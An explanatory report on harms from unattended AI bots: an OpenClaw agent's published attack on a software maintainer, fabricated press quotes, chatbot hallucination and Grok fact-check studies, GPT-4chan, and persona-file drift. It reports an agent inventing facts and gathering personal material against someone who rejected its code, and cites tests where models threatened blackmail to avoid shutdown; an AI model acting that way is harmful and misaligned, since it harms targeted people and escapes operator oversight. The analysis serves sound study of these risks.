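Some people questioned whether the agent, Rathbun, had acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator came forward, said the available information could not establish whether Rathbun was an agent acting alone or a person pretending to be one. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value and said a mix of generated text and human intervention was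 likely. Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), commented that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack broke too sharply from the agent's earlier posts, and suspected an operator who identified with the character and took its rejection personally. The AI Incident Database, which reprints the final post from The Shamblog, uses the word "Allegedly" in the title of its record.

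The operator's statement did not settle whether the software attacked on its own or on someone's orders, because it did not include the prompts and logs that would answer Feenberg. Shambaugh concedes that he cannot prove it acted on its own, and The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that he thinks the distinction barely matters. If someone ordered the attack, the software carried out targeted harassment on request, at little cost and with little chance that the person would be traced.

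Even if the operator ordered the attack, nobody may have reviewed the post before it went up. Shambaugh's 20% covers both an operator who typed "hit back at him" and went to bed and one who saw the attack under way and approved it. On his odds, the chance that nobody read the post first is therefore at least 75%, and probably somewhat higher.

### Four kinds of statement about a person

The attack mixes several kinds of statement, and checking facts helps with only some of them.

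| Kind of statement | Example from the attack | Result of a fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Excluding AI agents was Shambaugh's own decision | Fails, because the project had a rule |
| Guessed motive | He acted out of insecurity | No record to check it against |
| True but personal detail | Information about him from elsewhere online | Passes |
| Harsh opinion | His refusal was "gatekeeping" | Only the facts beneath it can be checked |

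Invented facts are the easiest to deal with, provided there is a source to check them against and someone willing to check. Shambaugh reports that the attack presented "hallucinated details as truth". A reader who compared it with the project's rules and the pull request could have caught at least the misstatement about who had decided what.

Guesses about motives are harder to handle because they can look like facts. The agent introduced its theory with "Here's what I think actually happened", but its next sentences state flatly that the code threatened Shambaugh. It then put a question in quotation marks as his private thought: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" Anyone who saw only that line would take it for something he had said. A fact-checker could confirm that he never said it but not whether he ever felt it, so an editor would have to decide that the agent should not have asserted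 it.

Accurate statements can also support an unfair charge. The 25% and 36% figures may both be right, and a checker who confirmed them might let the accusation of hypocrisy through. But Shambaugh had refused the code because of who submitted it and what the task was for, so the size of the gain was irrelevant. The agent also wrote that his reason for closing the request was not that it "broke anything". This is true, but it leaves out the failed tests that the agent had described on the same website a day earlier.

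Personal details can do more harm when they are accurate. A filter that blocks false claims will let through a person's home address, illness or old arrest if the information is correct. The right test is whether the detail is relevant to the subject, and almost nothing about a maintainer's private life is relevant to a dispute over chart-drawing code. Shambaugh also warns of blackmail, citing tests at Anthropic in which AI models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived. MJ Rathbun made no such threat, but it did gather personal material about someone who stood in the way of its task, which would also be the first step in blackmail.

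Opinions require the most judgment, because some of the agent's were defensible. A person could argue in good faith, even angrily, that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. But it was unfair to make one volunteer's character the subject over a routine decision that followed his project's rule. An editor could have kept the argument and cut the name. The same words about a head of government's policy might be ordinary criticism, so a word list can't separate fair criticism from unfair. A second model could do so only if its context included who the person was and what had happened.

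### How a claim about a person spreads

The post attacking Shambaugh was public and had his full name in its title, so a search for him could bring it up. He expected a human who found it to be confused, and then to ask him about it or click through to GitHub. He was more worried about other software finding it. For example, an employer might ask ChatGPT to review his job application, and the chatbot might find the post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. He has not reported that this happened.

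He asked several chatbots to research the affair, but their safety filters often ended the conversation, which he attributed to the sensitivity of the subject. Two readers replied that people had been covering the agent's GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If so, the phrase would explain those refusals. A chatbot that refuses can repeat neither the accusation nor the rebuttal, so the person asking has to rely on search results.

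On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack that quoted several sentences from Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One of them, which The Shamblog reproduces, warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". The invented quotes sounded like him and agreed with his views, so readers had no reason to doubt them, though comparing them with his blog would have shown within minutes that they were false.

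Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up because his site blocks AI programs from reading it. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, gave a different explanation in a statement that Pixel Envy reprints. He says he tried to extract exact quotations with an AI tool, which refused because the blog post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. 404 Media adds that he was ill and hurrying, and used ChatGPT's paraphrase as though it were Shambaugh's wording. If that is right, ChatGPT had the real text, and the false quotations resulted from Edwards's mistake.

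People wrote and published this story under two bylines, and the site had a written policy against running unlabeled AI-generated material. The falsehoods still got through because nobody compared the quotations with the original.

Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (Daring Fireball, 2026) quotes a Futurism report that the editor-in-chief apologized after Shambaugh pointed out that the quotations were false. So the correction depended on the victim reading the story. The site later fired Edwards (OECD, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*, 2026). Shambaugh held this up as a system of trust working as it should, since a newsroom has a reputation to lose and readers know whom to blame, but these restraints don't apply to an anonymous agent.

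When Ars Technica retracted its story, it said the story had not met its standards. Some people took this to mean that the facts of the wider affair were wrong, when the problem was in the site's own coverage. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state the specific reason for withdrawing it. In skeptical coverage, Pixel Envy mistakenly reported that the agent had deleted its attack. Shambaugh later said the post was still up, which he took as evidence that the operator was absent. Within about a week, someone looking into the affair could find a false account of Shambaugh's motives, false quotations from him, a retraction that seemed to cast doubt on the whole affair, and a mistaken report that the attack was gone.

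Answering the attack had its own drawback, because a rebuttal under the target's name leads more people to the accusation. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* describes Shambaugh as having come forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy". He was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his details from data brokers, he understood how OpenClaw agents worked, and he had hours free to write a reply that could compete with the attack in search results. He thought this had worked "for now", but added that the next thousand people would not be ready.

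### Other cases

A search engine can generate a false accusation without relying on a hostile post. According to *ai agents*, a page of the blog Techdirt (Moody, 2026), a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. The summaries had falsely tied two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the AI had confused them with other, disreputable firms and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to. This case involved search summaries about companies, but a bot that posts about named people could make the same kind of error. If it confused two people with similar names, it could accuse the wrong one of a crime while linking to accurate reports about the other.

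The evidence of deliberate harassment by bots is weaker. A reader commented on Shambaugh's final post that a stalker had programmed 300 bots to send insults using the reader's personal information. The reader reported deleting a social media page as a result. The comment is anonymous and does not establish that a language model wrote the insults. The Decoder reports Shambaugh's warning that one person running a hundred agents could now target thousands of people. This is a forecast, but the attack on Shambaugh took little effort. According to its log, the agent used two commands to find Shambaugh's record and three more to publish the attack.

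On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack, Matias (2026), a researcher at Cornell University, asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. Any such collection would probably miss many cases, because a target who didn't know the attacker was an AI agent would probably report ordinary abuse by a person. That target would also have reason to be more frightened than Shambaugh was. He had recognized MJ Rathbun as an agent before it attacked him, so he knew he was not dealing with an obsessive stranger who might wish him physical harm.

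## False statements about events and facts

Bots also get events and plain facts wrong. In June 2025, the X accounts of Grok and of the AI search company Perplexity both confirmed a false story about a Chinese cargo plane in Iran, according to NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Such errors occur mainly when a model uses the most common wording although the facts are unusual, guesses where it has no information, or repeats a false source it has just read. A check that catches one of these kinds of error often misses the others.

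### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A language model picks likely words without checking whether the resulting sentence is true. In Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, the AI researcher Thanh Thi Nguyen likens models more to imitators of language than to lie detectors. The likely wording often states something that used to be true, or that is true in most places. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots that presented old figures as current and gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Both errors would be expected if the training text contains one version of a fact far more often than another.

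Models tend to guess when their training text had little or nothing on the subject. Asked when a village bridge opened, a model can always produce a year, because some year is a likely next word. It could also reply that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage that. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, points out that most tests give a mark for a correct answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 marks on average, and a blank scores zero. If a mark is deducted for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 marks on average, and guessing scores better than a blank only when the chance of being right is above one half.

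A bot that searches the web can also repeat false claims it finds there. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, between which they gained live search. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard blames unreliable websites, some of which Russian disinformation operations had set up or supplied. It tests chatbots on falsehoods that are already circulating, so the 35% does not apply to ordinary questions.

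Asking a model the same question several times will expose many guesses, because an invented year tends to change between runs. An outdated rule tends to come out the same every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the error. A web search may correct the rule, but it can also bring in a false source, and catching that requires judging which sites to trust. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models did better when researchers chose the evidence for them.

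### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing by asking models difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models answer without tools or documents, and a wrong answer scores lower than an admission of ignorance (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The firm's measure of guessing, the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

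In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with a rate of 50% can get far fewer than half of all questions wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is roughly the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59% right and under 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but gave only about a quarter as many false answers. That is probably better for a bot whose posts nobody reads first, although its operator would have to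 accept that it often gives no answer.

These rates have changed considerably within a year and have not always fallen. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, though some of the increase may be because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

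The test doesn't show how often a bot's posts are false, because its questions are harder than most of what people discuss online and a bot that can search may find an answer its model lacks. It also can't measure errors that come from repeating a false source, because the models have nothing to read during the test.

### Grok as a public fact-checker

Grok's X account is the best-studied bot that answers factual questions in public. Users who doubt a post can tag the account in a reply and ask "is this true?" Grok's answers often have fewer than 450 characters, which leaves little room for qualifications (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and classed 17.8% as requests to verify something. Most replies reached only a small audience.

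The main evidence on accuracy comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a study of about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

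*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarizes a later version of the study, which used 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). With so few posts, chance could move either figure by several points. The result shows that many of the posts people ask about are hard to rate. It doesn't show that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, since by that reasoning the fact-checkers would have been wrong almost as often. xAI has since replaced Grok 3, so the figures may not hold for the model the account uses now.

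Wack and Warren's study covers January and February 2026. They took a 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this", which gave them 47,899 queries. After removing deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and called 51.4% true.

That percentage describes Grok's verdicts, not their accuracy. As a partial check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search judge a sample of 600 queries. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is only partly reassuring, because two models that read the same false web page can agree and both be wrong. Readers would also have had trouble checking the answers, since only 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link, and 59.8%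 referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Breaking news and pictures

Bots do worse than average on recent events, particularly with images. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war. It found that Grok answered inconsistently and handled AI-generated media poorly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the problem persisted during that year's conflict in the Middle East. Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

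Timing probably explains part of this. In the first hours of an event, a search may return many copies of a rumor and no accurate report, because reporters are still checking. NewsGuard gives this explanation for the results of its June 2025 audit, in which eleven leading AI models repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40% of the time.

Full Fact's tests suggest that late reporting is not the whole explanation. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) described 39 major errors it had recorded over five months of asking chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Some models gave false answers even after Full Fact had published a correction. The charity tested chatbots through the access that companies sell to developers, not through posting accounts, and OpenAI and Google both raised objections. The type of access can matter, since Renault and colleagues found that versions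 of Grok reached through developer access agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account did. Because Full Fact asked about known falsehoods, its count doesn't give a general error rate.

Chatbots did better in another test that month. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, all dating from December 2025 or later. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and Huo, who reported the test for NPR, found that they passed on falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests are compatible because a propaganda story that has circulated for months usually has a published rebuttal for a chatbot to find, while a picture posted that morning usually does not.

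The news site Indicator similarly says Grok may be more right than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or war images.

### A false headline under the BBC's name

Software can also publish news without an editor. In late 2024, Apple's iPhones began showing AI-written summaries of news alerts, labelled with the name of the outlet that had sent the alerts. That December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

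After the BBC complained, Apple promised better labelling, as Tech.co's *Study* (2025) mentions, and in January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news apps. Readers still could not have learned from a better label what the BBC had reported.

The model was given an accurate source in this case, so checking the source's reliability would not have caught the error. Anyone comparing the summary with the original alerts would have seen it immediately. Models of that period often made such mistakes. According to Tech.co, the BBC tested chatbots on questions about the news in December 2024 and found clear factual errors in a fifth of the answers. More than a tenth contained quotations wrongly attributed to BBC articles.

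### What people would have believed otherwise

Public bots also correct false posts, so a fair assessment compares them with what people would have posted or believed without them. On X the main alternative is Community Notes, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a note. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, whereas Grok's typical reply took 59 seconds. X's rules also prevent the display of any note that confirms a post, however highly volunteers rate it. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of these posts were true, and Grok was often the only source on the page that confirmed this.

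People seem to take such answers seriously. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies, although reactions to Grok split along party lines when participants knew which model had written the answer. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people learn as much about politics from using conversational AI as from searching the internet themselves.

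People may also face less abuse when they correct misinformation through a bot. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 made by calling on Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the human corrections and none of the Grok corrections. The sample was small and came from manual searches, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

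A persuasive fact-check does harm when its verdict is wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early randomized experiment, found that people believed true headlines less after a model wrongly labelled them false, and believed dubious headlines more when the model was unsure. Today's models make fewer such errors, but each error presumably still misleads readers in the same way.

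Grok may also be displacing Community Notes volunteers. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how the program would have developed if X had not introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. A projection can't rule out other reasons for the shortfall. If Grok did cause it, some posts now get a quick answer from a bot instead of a slower one that several people have approved.

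Nobody has yet measured the overall effect of Grok's replies on what X users believe. That would require counting how many people the replies moved from a false belief to a true one, and how many they moved the other way. Wack and Warren could see the replies but not whether anyone accepted them.

The case for Grok also depends on users asking it questions. A person who tags the account already doubts the post and wants an answer, so even an imperfect reply may leave them better informed. A bot that posts news on a schedule isn't responding to a reader's doubts, and if it hadn't published a false report, it would usually have posted nothing.

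## What the operator sets in advance

Operators who never read their bot's posts still influence all of them through choices they make before the bot starts. They choose the text the model learns from, the persona file and, if the bot writes several drafts, the rule for picking one. A mistake in any of these can affect every post until someone corrects it. Most owners of OpenClaw agents leave the training to the company whose model they rent, but they are responsible for the persona file.

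### Training data and GPT-4chan

An operator can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on text the operator chooses. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available base model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan. He took the posts from a public dataset that researchers had compiled to study the board. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) gives the dataset's size as 134.5 million posts covering three and a half years.

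Kilcher first ran one bot on /pol/, then added nine more. In 24 hours they made about 15,000 posts, or roughly one per bot per minute. The Next Web reports that this was more than a tenth of everything posted on the board that day. He then upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000.

Many readers took the bots for a person. Kilcher had made the posts appear to come from the Seychelles, so users called the poster "seychelles anon", according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022). Some suspected a government agent or a whole team, because one person could hardly write so much. Others guessed that it was a bot, but Mellor reports that some users rejected the idea because the replies did not read like a bot's. Blank posts eventually exposed the bots. Real users often post a picture without words, so the training text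 contained many blank posts. The model learned to produce them too, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher removed the bots, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the training text contains, including things the operator never noticed. Kilcher's model produced blank posts, which he had no use for, and hateful ones, even when nothing in the context invited them. The Verge quotes a user who tried the model four times with harmless tweets. One response was a single racial slur, and a sentence about climate change led to a conspiracy theory about Jews.

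Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had exposed people to the model without their knowledge, on a forum with many teenage users, and had then put it online for anyone to download. She said no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, though she saw nothing wrong with building such a model and testing how it behaved. Vee (2022) points out in *Automated Trolling* that Kilcher didn't need a board's approval because he was working outside any institution. By 5 July, 360 people had signed a public statement condemning what he had done. Hugging Face, the site hosting the model, restricted access to it and then removed it, but The Gradient (2022) reports that people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

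Kilcher called the project a prank. He said users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language, and he asked his critics for one concrete instance of harm. One critic compared this to a polluter demanding to see a case of lung cancer caused by his own smoke. The comparison is fair, because any harm would have been spread thinly over many readers, and nobody measured how the posts affected them. The lack of a documented victim is therefore weak evidence that the bots were harmless. The objection about consent doesn't depend on harm, since the bots deceived their readers. Kilcher later told The Verge that his main criticism of himself would be that he decided to start the project.

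He also pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-J and the larger GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. An operator choosing among the three by that score alone would have picked GPT-4chan, the one trained on /pol/. The Gradient explains that the result means little because all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a model could improve its score by forgetting some misconceptions and answering more randomly.

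/pol/ is an obviously harmful source of training data, but milder sources can cause trouble too. Suppose an operator wants a local news bot to sound like the town it covers, and fine-tunes a model on ten years of comments from the town's forum. If arguments draw the most comments, the data will contain far more hostile comments than friendly ones. It will also contain rumors about named shopkeepers and councillors. The bot may learn these rumors along with the local turns of phrase.

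Fine-tuning a model on a narrow, unsafe dataset can also make it behave harmfully or deceptively outside the area of that training, according to work by Betley and colleagues cited in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025).

### How Frank chose its posts

The Tumblr bot nostalgebraist-autoresponder, known as Frank, began with much tamer data, its operator's own blog. The operator, who writes as nostalgebraist, first intended it to amuse friends by imitating the blog. The early versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, and were mostly incoherent. The last version ran on Meta's Llama 1 13B and made far more sense.

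As Frank became popular, nostalgebraist began trying to entertain Tumblr users in general and added more and more text from other people's blogs to the training data. The original blog became "a pinch of salt in an ocean", and the bot drifted toward a generic Tumblr style even when the context contained nostalgebraist's username. A final round of training on the blog alone restored some of the original voice. The extra data did no obvious harm, but it changed the bot in a way its operator had not intended.

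For each of Frank's posts, the model wrote about ten drafts, and several classifiers (small programs that score or sort text) helped select one to publish. The most important classifier predicted engagement, meaning whether a post would get many likes and reblogs compared with other posts from around the same time. The classifiers worked from the language model's internal activity as it processed a draft, which saved memory because nostalgebraist did not have to run a separate large model. A draft that people would share to mock it could get as high an engagement score as one they would share because they liked it.

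Such a rule can go wrong. Suppose a bot writes ten drafts about a new bus timetable. Nine describe the changes or joke about the waiting times, and one calls the transport manager corrupt. Accusations have attracted the most attention in the past, so the classifier ranks that draft first and the software publishes it.

Suppose each draft independently has a 10% chance of being provocative. If the software picked a draft at random, 10% of posts would be provocative. The chance that all ten drafts are calm is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one is provocative about 65% of the time. If the classifier always picks a provocative draft when there is one, about 65% of posts will be provocative. Even if it does so only half the time, the share is about 33%.

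The model in this example still writes provocative drafts at the same rate, so an operator who tested it by reading random drafts would expect one bad post in ten but might get more than six. The proportional increase is even larger for rare faults. If one draft in a hundred is libelous and the classifier always favors such drafts, nearly one post in ten will be libelous.

nostalgebraist, who also moderated the bot, reports a happier result. Choosing by engagement often made Frank very funny, and if anything it made the bot less sycophantic. This fits the arithmetic, because selection raises the share of whatever the classifier ranks highest, and on Tumblr that was apparently jokes. Most likes and reblogs presumably come from onlookers, who have little reason to reward a bot for flattering somebody else. A chatbot trained on ratings from the person it is talking to has more reason to flatter.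 Still, the evidence is one operator's impression, supported by examples that nostalgebraist describes as cherry-picked. Frank also contradicted itself about its own traits from post to post, which isn't surprising if the rule rewarded each post separately and gave no credit for consistency.

An operator can go further and train the model on the winning drafts. El and Zou tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another model checked the posts for disinformation, such as an inflated death toll.

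Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The study's summary gives only the rise for social media, as "188.6% more disinformation". Posts that encouraged harmful behavior became slightly more common with both models, but remained below 2%. So training for engagement can make a bot less truthful, but the effect seems to depend on the model. An operator would have to measure it and could not rely on telling the model to be truthful, since El and Zou had given their models such an instruction and Qwen's rate still nearly tripled.

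### The Columbia experiment on persona files

A persona file is much easier to change than a model because an operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, as xAI did with Grok's instructions in July 2025. The best evidence on what these files do comes from thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran on Moltbook for a week.

One agent, the control, kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different persona file, four ran on a different model, and four had extra operating rules, which OpenClaw keeps in a separate file, AGENTS.md. These rules either gave agents full freedom to post or told them to be cautious, and either let them keep a memory of earlier sessions or told them not to. All thirteen agents followed the same checklist.

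Wilson and colleagues measured the length of posts and comments, the number of communities each agent wrote in, and several features of style. To measure disagreement, they counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" and divided by the number of sentences. The contrarian persona's score of 33% therefore means about one such phrase for every three sentences, not that a third of its posts disagreed with someone.

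| Agent | Difference from the control | Mean words | Disagreement markers per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona: speaks rarely, never explains | 9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona: explains everything fully | 261 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona: argues against consensus | 122 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona: reflects other agents' tone | 84 | 7.7 | 4 |
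| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: free to act, keeps memory | 89 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free to act, no memory | 66 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, keeps memory | 85 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 7.0 | 11 |

The persona files had the largest effects, and the agents followed them closely. Oracle's file specified one precise sentence instead of a paragraph and prohibited questions. Oracle's posts averaged nine words and contained no questions.

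The choice of model also affected how the bot wrote. With the same default persona, Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as the control, and all four alternative models used more disagreement markers. An operator who switches models to save money may therefore get a more argumentative bot without changing its persona.

The operating rules worked less predictably. Ghost had rules to prefer short responses and to think carefully before joining new communities, but its posts were slightly longer than the control's, and it wrote in eleven communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost wrote in so many because it had no memory and so formed no habit of returning to the same ones, though Drifter also had no memory and wrote in only five.

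The study had only one agent in each condition, so a difference could come from the threads an agent happened to find. Chance could hardly explain the gap between 9 words and 261, but it could easily explain the gap between 85 and 89. Differences could also come from the message that started each session. It told the control and persona agents to engage according to their persona file, the rules agents to follow their operating rules, and the model agents simply to engage with the platform. All four rules agents used fewer disagreement markers than the control, possibly because their message didn't mention a persona file, which encourages opinions.

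The experiment also measured style and not harm, and a polite correction can contain "but" as easily as an insult can.

A nine-word post has little room for a source or a qualification, so an agent with a persona like Oracle's will tend to state guesses as facts. Contrarian's file directs it to threads with strong consensus and prohibits personal attacks. If everyone in a thread agrees that a named person was wrongly accused, an agent following that file would look for a counterargument and could revive the accusation without insulting anyone.

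### Advice for a livelier persona

Many operators want a bot that sounds less bland. For them, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that the owner pastes in to have the agent rewrite its own persona file. The prompt tells the agent to have strong opinions, be brief, and stop hedging with "it depends". In a public post, the ban on hedging pushes the model to give a definite answer even when the honest answer is "it depends". Several lines in MJ Rathbun's persona file, which The Shamblog reprints, closely match the prompt.

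The prompt also has the agent delete every rule that sounds corporate, defined as any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. OpenClaw's default file, the *SOUL.md template*, contains rules against leaking private information and against taking unrequested public actions without checking first, and both could appear in such a handbook. An agent that followed the prompt literally might remove the two rules that matter most for an unattended bot, and an owner who only wanted the bot to be funnier might not notice.

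The guide warns owners to make sure the tone suits public replies, and it recommends keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md, which the prompt doesn't change. But an agent may follow a more specific instruction over a general rule in that file. Nine of the Columbia agents used the default AGENTS.md, which tells agents to ask before posting publicly. Their checklist told them to comment on posts in every session, and they did. They presumably treated the checklist as permission, which was reasonable in an experiment about posting. Still, an owner who relied on the general rule would have been wrong to expect the agents to ask before each post.

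### When a bot edits its own persona file

OpenClaw's default persona file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," which lets the bot edit its own persona. This adds a risk beyond that of a single bad post, because a bad line in the file can influence everything the bot writes until someone removes it.

Small edits can also add up. Suppose an agent begins with the instruction "be direct". After a dull week it changes this to "don't soften criticism", and after an argument to "call out people who are wrong". Each change is small, and the owner might have approved any of them. But the model is following the latest version when it makes the next edit, so nothing keeps the file close to what the owner first wrote.

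Restoring the original file may not undo the change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive ones. Under the edited version, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store memories of those exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style:

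- With the original description and no memories, the score was 2.0.
- With the edited description, it was 7.0, with or without the memories.
- With the original description restored and the memories kept, it was 5.4.

The edit raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the file was back to normal.

This was a small test with five problems and one family of models, and none of the answers were public posts. It also did not include a comparison agent that kept the original description throughout and dealt with the same users. Such an agent might have stored the same preference for speed and become just as decisive, in which case the memories would explain the result without the edited file. Either way, an operator who restores a persona file after a bad post should check the saved memories too.

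Drift can also go unnoticed because the agent's name and job title stay the same. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for running several personal agents, gives the example of a code reviewer whose persona file has gradually turned it into a general assistant. Other software still sends it code to review because it is still called "code-reviewer", and the system has no way to detect the change.

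Tallam points out that a person can read a persona file, compare it with an earlier version and restore the earlier version, none of which is easy with changes to a model's training. To prevent drift, Wilson and colleagues did not let any agent edit its own persona file. An operator who does the same can still get bad posts because of what the file says, but will know who wrote the file.

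## What a bot picks up from its surroundings

A bot can pass all its operator's tests and then fail in public, even with the same model and persona file. The operator usually chooses everything in the context during testing, but a live bot reads strangers' posts before it replies, so strangers write part of its context.

Suppose one thread in a thousand would make a bot write something vile. An operator who tries the bot on 200 randomly chosen threads has an 82% chance of seeing no vile replies. If the bot then answers 5,000 posts a day, it will write about five vile replies a day. That number will probably rise once people notice, because some will try to provoke more.

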